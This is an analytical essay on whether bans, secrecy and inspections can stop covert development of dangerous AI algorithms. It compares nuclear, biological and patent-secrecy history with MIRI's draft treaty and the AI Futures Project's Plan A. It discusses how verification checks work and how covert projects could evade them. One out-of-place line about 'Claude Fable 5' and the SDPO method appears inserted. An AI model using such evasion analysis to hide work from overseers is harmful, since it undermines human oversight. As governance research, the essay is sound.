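Some researchers argue that a ban can make people lose a skill as well as keep others from learning it, because skills disappear when nobody uses them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing the bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't easily write down. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns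 from a list of instructions. If weapons design stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, a government that wanted the bomb again would still have the textbooks but would need to redevelop the skills.

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to direct Los Alamos, thought three experienced physicists and a similar number of younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Less than three years after it was first planned, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

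Copying the bomb was also slow. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, and two of them separately supplied the design that the first Soviet bomb copied. The Soviet Union still took four years after the war to build it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Britain took five years, even though it started with more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. It planned a research establishment of under 400 people and ended up with more than 5,000. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

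A thorough leak didn't save these governments much time. Hirsch and Mathews estimated that Fuchs's atomic secrets saved one or perhaps two years. Claude Fable 5 had similar trouble with the SDPO training method, even though it had the paper.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that their computer programs could not replace judgment. Designers considered a forecast of a bomb's power good if it came within 25% of the result. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers in the mid-1990s, and the number was falling.

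MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in the argument. Each country spent much of its time producing nuclear material, and nobody can separate that from the time spent learning to design a weapon. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to play down computer programs, though those who favored a ban also said that tacit knowledge mattered. A government today can buy machines and software that do things people once had to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi also do not rule out that a group willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. In the Nth Country Experiment, newcomers designed a bomb on paper, which suggests that people can learn this part of the work.

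The argument about tacit knowledge fits hydrogen bombs less well than atomic bombs. Of the four countries that followed the United States, three moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States did. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most for the first step. A state that already trains large AI models has taken the equivalent step, and a ban on one method would leave its general skills intact.

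Other writers disagree about how quickly a country could relearn to build nuclear weapons. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* contrasts Jonathan Schell, who argued that the knowledge can't be erased from the world, with a writer named Ford, who thinks relearning weapons design after a long absence can be "terribly hard". They could both be right, since Schell meant the knowledge in books and Ford meant the ability to use it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that losing tacit knowledge helps make disarmament hard to reverse, as does dismantling the institutions and materials. None of this has been tested directly. South Africa gave up its few bombs around 1990 and has not tried to rebuild them.

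AI research does involve tacit knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the "taste" that lets experienced researchers recognize a promising problem, which a spy can't easily steal. But this skill would fade only if people stopped doing similar work, and under Plan A thousands of researchers would keep theirs by continuing to train models. MIRI's treaty would stop much more of the research for longer, which is closer to the conditions that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. Even then, some of the skill could outlast the researchers, because somebody could save a copy of an AI agent that had learned to run training experiments.

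### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it that year and was one of the three governments that administered its membership. Within about two years, it had set up Biopreparat, which ran a secret weapons program behind a civilian pharmaceutical business. The program grew to dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees.

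The convention had no inspectors, so its other members had to rely on intelligence and luck. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible. Proof of the larger program came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then pressed Soviet leaders in private, and inspectors visited in 1991. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed. Matthew Meselson and colleagues traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the laboratory in a 1994 study.

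Other governments therefore had no serious grounds to suspect the program for about seven years, and no insider's account of it for about seventeen. Plan A aims for a delay of about ten years, so a covert AI project that stayed hidden for that long could wait out the pause.

The case is also evidence against the idea that a large project will expose itself. An earlier section used a formula with a yearly chance p that any one member reveals the project, and applied it with values of 0.5% and 0.1%. If the Soviet program had an average of 20,000 people over the 16 years before Pasechnik left, one decisive defection in 320,000 person-years implies a p of about 0.0003%, less than 1/300 of the smaller value. Many employees probably didn't know what they were working on, and few could leave the country, so the formula's assumption that any member might reveal the project was far from true. A covert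 project in a more open country would probably not keep its secret so well, but one in a closed country might. China is already restricting travel by its AI experts.

### Failures in biology

The Soviet Union broke the ban successfully, but other programs, such as Iraq's and South Africa's, achieved much less. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares several programs and finds that building and organizing expertise was harder than getting materials. Secrecy also slowed the work, even in the Soviet program, because it kept teams from learning from one another.

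The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example of a private group seeking such weapons, had plenty of money and some trained scientists. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents, but nobody is known to have fallen ill as a result. The cult then turned to a chemical weapon, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

These failures support the view that a ban can prevent people from developing a weapon by keeping skilled people away and forcing everyone else to work in secret. But we mostly know about programs that were discovered, and Aum's failures may owe more to poor management than to the difficulty of the science. A private AI group would also get feedback that Aum lacked, because it can safely measure a small model's performance within hours and try again the next day.

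### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. They worried that the work might accidentally create dangerous microbes. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, researchers in laboratories that published their work openly respected it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

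This was a taboo in the sense used here, and the conditions for it were unusually favorable. The people asking for restraint were the ones who would have done the experiments, and relatively few laboratories could do them at the time. The main reason to do the work was to publish it, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble doing so. The pause lasted only about seven months, after which researchers were allowed to resume.

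None of this applied to the weapons program that the Soviet government was building at about the same time, partly to exploit the new genetics. Its scientists did not need to publish, and their government wanted the results. The pause therefore suggests that a taboo can work among researchers who compete for credit. Plan A's public research depends on such researchers, but a covert project would recruit people who do not need credit.

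### What secrecy orders did to American inventors

Most of these cases show whether determined governments got what they wanted. There is much less evidence about how secrecy affects everyone else's research, and the best of it comes from the Second World War. From 1940 the US Patent Office could withhold inventors' patents and issue secrecy orders like those cryptographers received in 1978. Violators faced up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, and withdrew nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

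Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the applications in archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy, and the resulting patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical ones, so a simple comparison with other patents would mislead. Gross therefore compared secret patents with one another. Nearly all the orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could have spent five years under secrecy and one from 1945 only a few months. Gross also compared each secret patent with others from the same year and field and, as a check, used about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left alone.

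Longer secrecy reduced later invention. Among companies without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those filed in 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials had considered but left open did not show this pattern. The gap appeared mainly in citations by patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. The field seems to have lost a generation of follow-up inventions because of secrecy, but people did not permanently forget the ideas.

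The orders also changed what companies worked on. Companies that received many of them were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small companies. This is some evidence that a ban could keep people out of a field even after the ban ends.

Gross also tested whether secrecy worked, by tracking 1,143 new words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents, or in a large collection of digitized books, than words from open ones. When the orders ended in 1945, the words from secret patents became much more common in both, so secrecy did keep the ideas out of print. However, an independent inventor might have used a different word, and a foreign intelligence service would not have published anything, so the test can't detect independent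 invention or spying, the two ways a covert project would be most likely to get a method.

Companies with wartime research contracts showed no measurable loss of later invention. They could get permission to share secret work with suppliers and other trusted parties. A covert government project would resemble those contractors more than the small companies, because its members could share findings with each other. The orders also covered only a few years and a small fraction of inventions. They restricted disclosure but left research legal. An algorithm ban would restrict both disclosure and research, so it might reduce follow-up work more.

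Officials found it easier to impose secrecy than to lift it. A wartime official described a "natural tendency" among reviewers to play it safe and leave secrecy orders in place. If AI regulators behave the same way, a ban on a class of methods is likely to outlast the reason for it, and researchers who expect that will have more incentive to leave the field or move somewhere without a ban.

### Which features AI methods share

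Secrecy and bans worked better where a weapon needed things inspectors could see or count. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs to make nuclear weapons: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists from several fields, institutions that can run a huge construction project, and a test site. A biological program needs much less. The table compares both with a banned AI method.

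| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | AI algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare materials | Yes, uranium or plutonium | Few | None for the method itself, but large-scale use needs advanced chips |
| Visible facilities | Yes, including plants and test sites | Few, and they resemble ordinary drug factories | None for small experiments, large data centers for big training runs |
| Hands-on skill | A great deal | A great deal | Some, though AI agents are taking over more of the engineering |
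| Clear line between allowed and forbidden | Fairly clear for materials and tests | Unclear, because the same research serves medicine | Unclear, because the same method can train a harmless model or a dangerous one |

Early research on a new AI method is most like biological research, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and its purpose is hard to tell from the work itself. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with this by banning research for hostile purposes and allowing the same research for peaceful ones. An algorithm ban can't easily copy that rule, because a method that a company uses for an ordinary product may itself be dangerous. Using the method in a very large training run is more like nuclear work, because inspectors could look for chips, buildings and electricity. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, even the small, covert South African nuclear program was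 well known to American intelligence.

Controls on information and controls on materials also depend on each other. After the war, the United States and Britain tried to keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb by buying up the world's best uranium ore. The ore left to the Soviets was too poor for the simplest kind of bomb but good enough to make plutonium, and spies had given them a design for a plutonium bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the failure to protect information undermined the attempt to control materials. A leaked or reinvented method that cuts the computation needed for training would undermine a limit on chips in the same way. An algorithm of the kind Steven Byrnes expects would have none of the features that made nuclear weapons comparatively easy to control.

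## How proposed bans would be written, checked and enforced

A treaty on AI methods has to describe ideas, including some that nobody has had yet, whereas a treaty on nuclear weapons can name uranium and plutonium. The most complete attempt at such an AI treaty so far is MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, which covers research, training runs and chips and gives inspectors ways to check all three.

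### What research the draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of work:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways of training on scattered chips that would let somebody build superintelligence outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
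- better designs for AI chips

The last three partly protect the inspections. More efficient chips, for example, use less electricity for the same work, so a data center full of them is easier to hide.

Under the draft, an international technical body would divide restricted research into two categories, controlled and banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the body's reviewers, and stop banned research. The draft doesn't list the methods in either category. A division of the technical body would do that, and could revise the lists as the field changes.

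Under the draft, governments also may not assist, encourage or share banned research, which includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long because research can cross borders. If a company in one country hires someone in a second to do banned research on chips in a third, all three governments have to stop it.

A second version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. Its Article VIII covers any improvement, however small, in the methods behind leading models that raises their abilities or efficiency, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. From the day the treaty took effect, it would cover research into some of the brain-like algorithms that Steven Byrnes worries about. Under the narrower text, regulators would first have to decide that such work materially advances toward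 superintelligence, and by then the key results might be on the internet.

The broader text would also cover much harmless work, such as a change that makes training 2% cheaper. Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, acknowledges in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

### Limits on training runs

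The draft limits the number of operations in a training run because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
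| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that anyone could keep without monitoring, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The last rule exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit by mid-2025. Many of these models are free to download, so governments can't stop people from using them but can try to prevent large modifications.

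Runs in the middle band may use only methods on an approved list. Such a list reveals less than a list of banned methods, because it never has to name a new and dangerous method. It also helps inspectors, because an unfamiliar method in the code for a training run probably means that somebody has done forbidden research. This check is most likely to catch a group that finds a method using a few chips and then tries to use it in a large legal data center.

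The thresholds do much less to prevent the discovery itself. All the experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the amount that would require a report. The draft therefore relies almost entirely on the research ban to prevent the next such discovery.

### What the checks could detect

The draft's lead author has since published a longer list, with 28 possible checks, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Some of them are not yet developed enough to use. The table covers the main checks from both texts.

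| Check | What it could detect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with researchers | A known expert who has gone back to forbidden work | An up-to-date list of experts |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | A covert project, or chips that a government has not declared | An insider who is willing to report it |
| Auditors inside an organization | Forbidden research at a company or institute that inspectors already know | Full access to the organization's work |
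| Review of code and data before a training run | A method that is not on the approved list | Monitored chips |
| Tests of new models | Abilities that the permitted chips and methods can't explain | Access to the models |
| The limit on unmonitored chips | Undeclared clusters with more than 16 H100e | Finding the cluster, which gets harder as clusters get smaller |

Most of these checks apply to organizations that have declared themselves. Scher would also have an AI system read all their code and experiment records and report only apparent violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Monitoring declared data centers might be fairly cheap. Plan A estimates that it would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

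Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that kept whistleblowers quiet and offer them and their families asylum. Scher also suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Soviet biological weapons program was exposed only after someone defected, and offers like these might bring a defector forward sooner.

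Under the MIRI draft, a government that receives a credible report could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the inspection would need consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness because these two countries could hide the largest projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, gives a suspected country no right to refuse, though no government has yet demanded such an inspection.

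Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. The draft estimates that intelligence services could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100e, might or might not find one with 1,000, and would have great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario includes a covert project with 500,000 H100e in total, is less optimistic.

A ban would also discourage people whom inspectors never visit, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses informally that total effort on leading AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The simple model of reinvention gives very different results across that range, assuming that the open field would have found a method in a year and that diminishing returns are as strong as the AI Futures Project's best guess implies (a = 0.78). With 10% of the effort left, the average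 wait is 6 years and the chance of discovery within ten years is 81%. With 1% left, the average wait is 36 years and the chance is 24%. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it covers everyone still doing the research, so a single covert project would have only part of that effort.

The guess also assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do most of it, a covert project needs only chips and a good enough model. Scher suggests preventing the development of such models, for example by capping code at 5% of their training data and requiring them to score poorly on tests of AI research. Evaluators can't yet determine the most a model can do, so a low score would not prove that a model is unable to do the research.

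Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Knowing where AI researchers work and being able to read their code would help a government that wanted to silence them for reasons unrelated to the ban.

### Who would decide about continual learning

Definitions are hardest to apply to a discovery that nobody planned for. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning in 2031. Continual learning would let an AI system keep learning on the job from relatively small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly because nearly all research is public.

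The method would have enormous economic value. But regulators judge whether a model is safe by studying it before release, which no longer works if the model can gain new abilities afterwards. The method is also described in the scenario as "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining and threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators then work out the details.

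By the time of the phone call, the company has already published its code and results. The ban can stop legal companies from developing the method further, but a covert project can start from that work. The project would still have to finish the method, because the results were preliminary. In the earlier calculation for a project with 1/400 of the field's resources, a hint that made the search five times faster raised the chance of success within ten years from 9% to 38%. Working code might help more.

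The ban's wording would reveal very little, because AI researchers already want continual learning. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says the lack of it is the main thing keeping current models from doing research faster than people. A covert project would instead learn from the Chinese company which approach looks promising.

MIRI's draft would probably cover the research, but somebody would have to judge from early results whether it "significantly" raises abilities. The draft counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters as training, including a model adjusting itself while in use. But learning from a small amount of data could take far fewer than 10^22 operations, in which case the limits on operations would not apply and nobody would have to report the training.

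Continual learning would also make chips harder to monitor. Inspectors would let data centers run existing models but not train large new ones, and the draft relies on technical differences, such as how much data passes between chips, to tell the two activities apart. A model that learns while it serves customers is running and training at the same time.

The two plans also differ in what happens while governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could restrict the method immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the Executive Council would have to approve the restriction, and China could refuse. Even then, the method would be unavailable for runs above 10^22 operations, because it would not be on the approved list and the United States could veto adding it. Under Plan A, the method stays legal until the governments agree to restrict it.

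The scenario's general rule is that a training practice is banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe. In a post on the scenario, a critic argues that this is not a decision procedure. The critic says international agreements are supposed to limit what countries can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system does, whereas Plan A lets each side see what the other is doing and then leaves them to threaten each other.

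Plan A's final sanction is what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country keeps its data centers where the other can destroy them. The critic thinks governments would want to know what happens before that point, and asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" The critic also suspects that the gap is deliberate, since any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

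One of the plan's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better one if someone suggested it. The author also argued that handling cases as they arise, with all research in the open, would still be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the missing structure would keep countries from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be the opinion of experts who often disagree.

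MIRI's draft has much of the structure the critic wants, including deadlines, vetoes and a process for complaints. It would not settle the continual-learning dispute either, since the United States and China can veto each other's proposals, and their leaders would probably end up discussing it by phone anyway. The structure would mainly help by setting what companies may do in the meantime. If a disputed method stays off the approved list by default, the country that wants to use it has to persuade the other. That default is safer than Plan A's, though it might lead a country that expects to make most of the discoveries to refuse to sign.

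### Publishing everything or restricting publication

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public, including code and experiments, but keep trained models and some of the data secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares this policy, total research transparency, with three alternatives and gives a very rough guess of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. The last column shows how much a covert project that does no research of its own would gain from these leaks. The calculation assumes that legal methods improve threefold a year for five years, or 243-fold in total, and that the project receives the leaked share of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. If 67% leaks, for example, the gain is 3^(5 × 0.67), or about 40-fold.

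| Policy | Who can see the research | Share that leaks | Covert project's gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | 40-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at a secure site, with edited reports for the public | 47% | 13-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site | 14% | 2-fold |
| Shutdown of large-scale research | Nobody, because there is none | None | None |

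Total transparency looks worst in this table, but Plan A would also slow progress. If regulators held improvement to 30% a year, legal methods would become 3.7 times as efficient in five years. A project that received 67% of that progress would become 2.4 times as efficient, about the same gain as it would get from fast progress under the tightest secrecy. Plan A's case for publishing everything is therefore reasonable if regulators can slow the discovery of new methods. If they can't, publishing everything helps covert projects a great deal.

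To slow discovery, Plan A would use publishing to weaken companies' motive to look for better methods, and would steer companies toward bigger training runs and methods that work only at large scale. Steering works only if regulators can tell in advance which methods work only at large scale, and evidence from past methods suggests that this is hard.

The AI Futures Project's main reason for publishing is that it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Regulators who can't show research to outsiders have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, gives an example. When METR wanted to report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems, it had to justify each question in advance, and companies could remove information from the results. For months, only a small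 group at METR could see all the answers. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of doors that might be unlocked, instead of looking at the blueprints.

With total transparency, outsiders could check for violations themselves, and researchers at rival companies would have the skill and motive to point them out. But the METR researcher calls the proposal "a very tall order". Companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The researcher expects governments to settle for outside auditors, which would be closer to filtered transparency.

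Some critics of Plan A want the opposite policy, a law against publishing or teaching advanced AI methods. One argues that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their ideas freely, and that the transformer is the clearest case. Under this proposal, only people with security clearances could work on advanced methods, and Chinese and American officials would always be present in each other's laboratories. The critic sees the resulting slowdown as the main benefit. American secrecy orders in the Second World War reduced later invention in the fields they covered, which is some evidence that the proposal would slow AI progress.

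A Plan A author replied that restricting what researchers may tell one another would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support. Another participant argued that secrecy can't stop the two governments themselves from using a dangerous method. If they oversee each other's secret research, both learn every dangerous method it produces. They are also the governments best able to run large covert projects, so each could use the method without telling the other. The deal would then last only if both feared the method too much to use it, which is a more demanding condition than agreeing to a deal that each can check.

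The critic agreed that this would be very bad but thought it better than letting everyone have the method, because any delay gives people more time to find a way out. That seems right as far as covert projects are concerned, since restricting publication would do little to hinder the American and Chinese governments but would make things harder for private groups and other countries. The strongest argument for transparency is that bad decisions by regulators are a bigger danger than those other projects, and that secrecy would bring back the incentive to find new methods first. MIRI's draft avoids part of this dilemma by forbidding the research instead of moving it into guarded laboratories, so governments would have fewer secrets to share.

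### Limiting chips instead of methods

Governments could also limit computing power instead of regulating methods. *Plan A* describes a version of the plan that does this in its list of further work, and predicts that it would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips. It would also answer Tom Davidson's objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), which compares *Plan A* to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood.

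Under Plan A, the stock of computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040, while regulators hold methods back. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than in 2030 if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040, when a year of progress could take less than a day. With the AI Futures Project's best guess of 6 times instead of 5, those speedups would be 36 and about 1,300 times.

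A commenter replied that such speeds are unrealistic because some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips a project has. This objection casts the most doubt on the larger figure, but even a 25-fold speedup would leave governments only a couple of weeks to respond.

Under Plan A, companies can research new methods but have to publish them, and governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. By the late 2030s, a collection of banned methods could be public. A government that left the deal could apply all of them at once, on far more chips than a covert project would have.

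Plan A relies on the threat of destroying data centers to prevent this, and Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. A government that caught its rival cheating would have to decide within days whether to destroy the rival's data centers, knowing it would lose its own. The rival could already have copied its best models and methods somewhere safe. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could make the decision automatically. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

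Davidson's alternative is to stop making AI chips and let methods improve slowly, which would leave the world with much less unused computing power if the deal collapsed. But it would also help a covert project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, such a project would start with 1/400 of the world's computing power. If it never gained any chips, Plan A's growth would widen that gap to 40,000-fold by 2033 and 4 million-fold by 2040. A freeze on chip production would keep the gap at 400-fold, and every improvement in methods that leaked would make the project's chips more useful.

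Davidson acknowledges the leakage problem and suggests tighter security, methods that need large scale, and software that runs badly on chips outside legal data centers. Another drawback is that large models whose reasoning people can read are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning they can't. Davidson leans toward limiting chips but is not sure. The choice depends on which is the greater danger, a covert project or the collapse of the deal. The AI Futures Project considers a collapse or serious weakening of the deal by 2040 about five times as likely as a successful covert project, which supports Davidson's worry about collapse.

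MIRI's draft restricts both computing power and algorithms, so it would leave less unused computing power and fewer forbidden methods available. It also lets the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to leave the treaty and build superintelligence quickly.

### What American law would allow

American courts might strike down parts of a research ban. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, the numbers inside a trained model. The law would then give the most protection to what an algorithm ban most needs to restrict. Classifying AI research as secret would be a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance. Courts rarely allow such orders.

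Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for an agency that classifies AI research. But no appeals court has decided whether that act's "born secret" rule is constitutional, and the Bernstein case, about publishing encryption code, also ended without a binding ruling. Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to authorize such rules, so a president could not create them by order alone.

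Plan A would probably fare better in American courts on this point. It restricts what companies do with a method on their chips, not what researchers write about it, and courts generally give governments more room to regulate conduct than speech. Forcing companies to publish their trade secrets would bring other legal challenges. MIRI's ban on publishing and teaching is more open to legal challenge, and a treaty would not change that, because treaties also have to respect the Constitution.

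American policy in 2026 mostly concerned models and companies rather than methods. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one week in June when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act.

The closest thing to an algorithm ban in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A law that bans finished systems by their traits doesn't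 have to describe a dangerous method in advance, but regulators would need to see a system to know that it broke the law, and a covert project would not show it to them. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

The government can act quickly against a known company under existing law. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. But the withdrawal only kept customers from using the models, and Anthropic's researchers still knew how they had built them.
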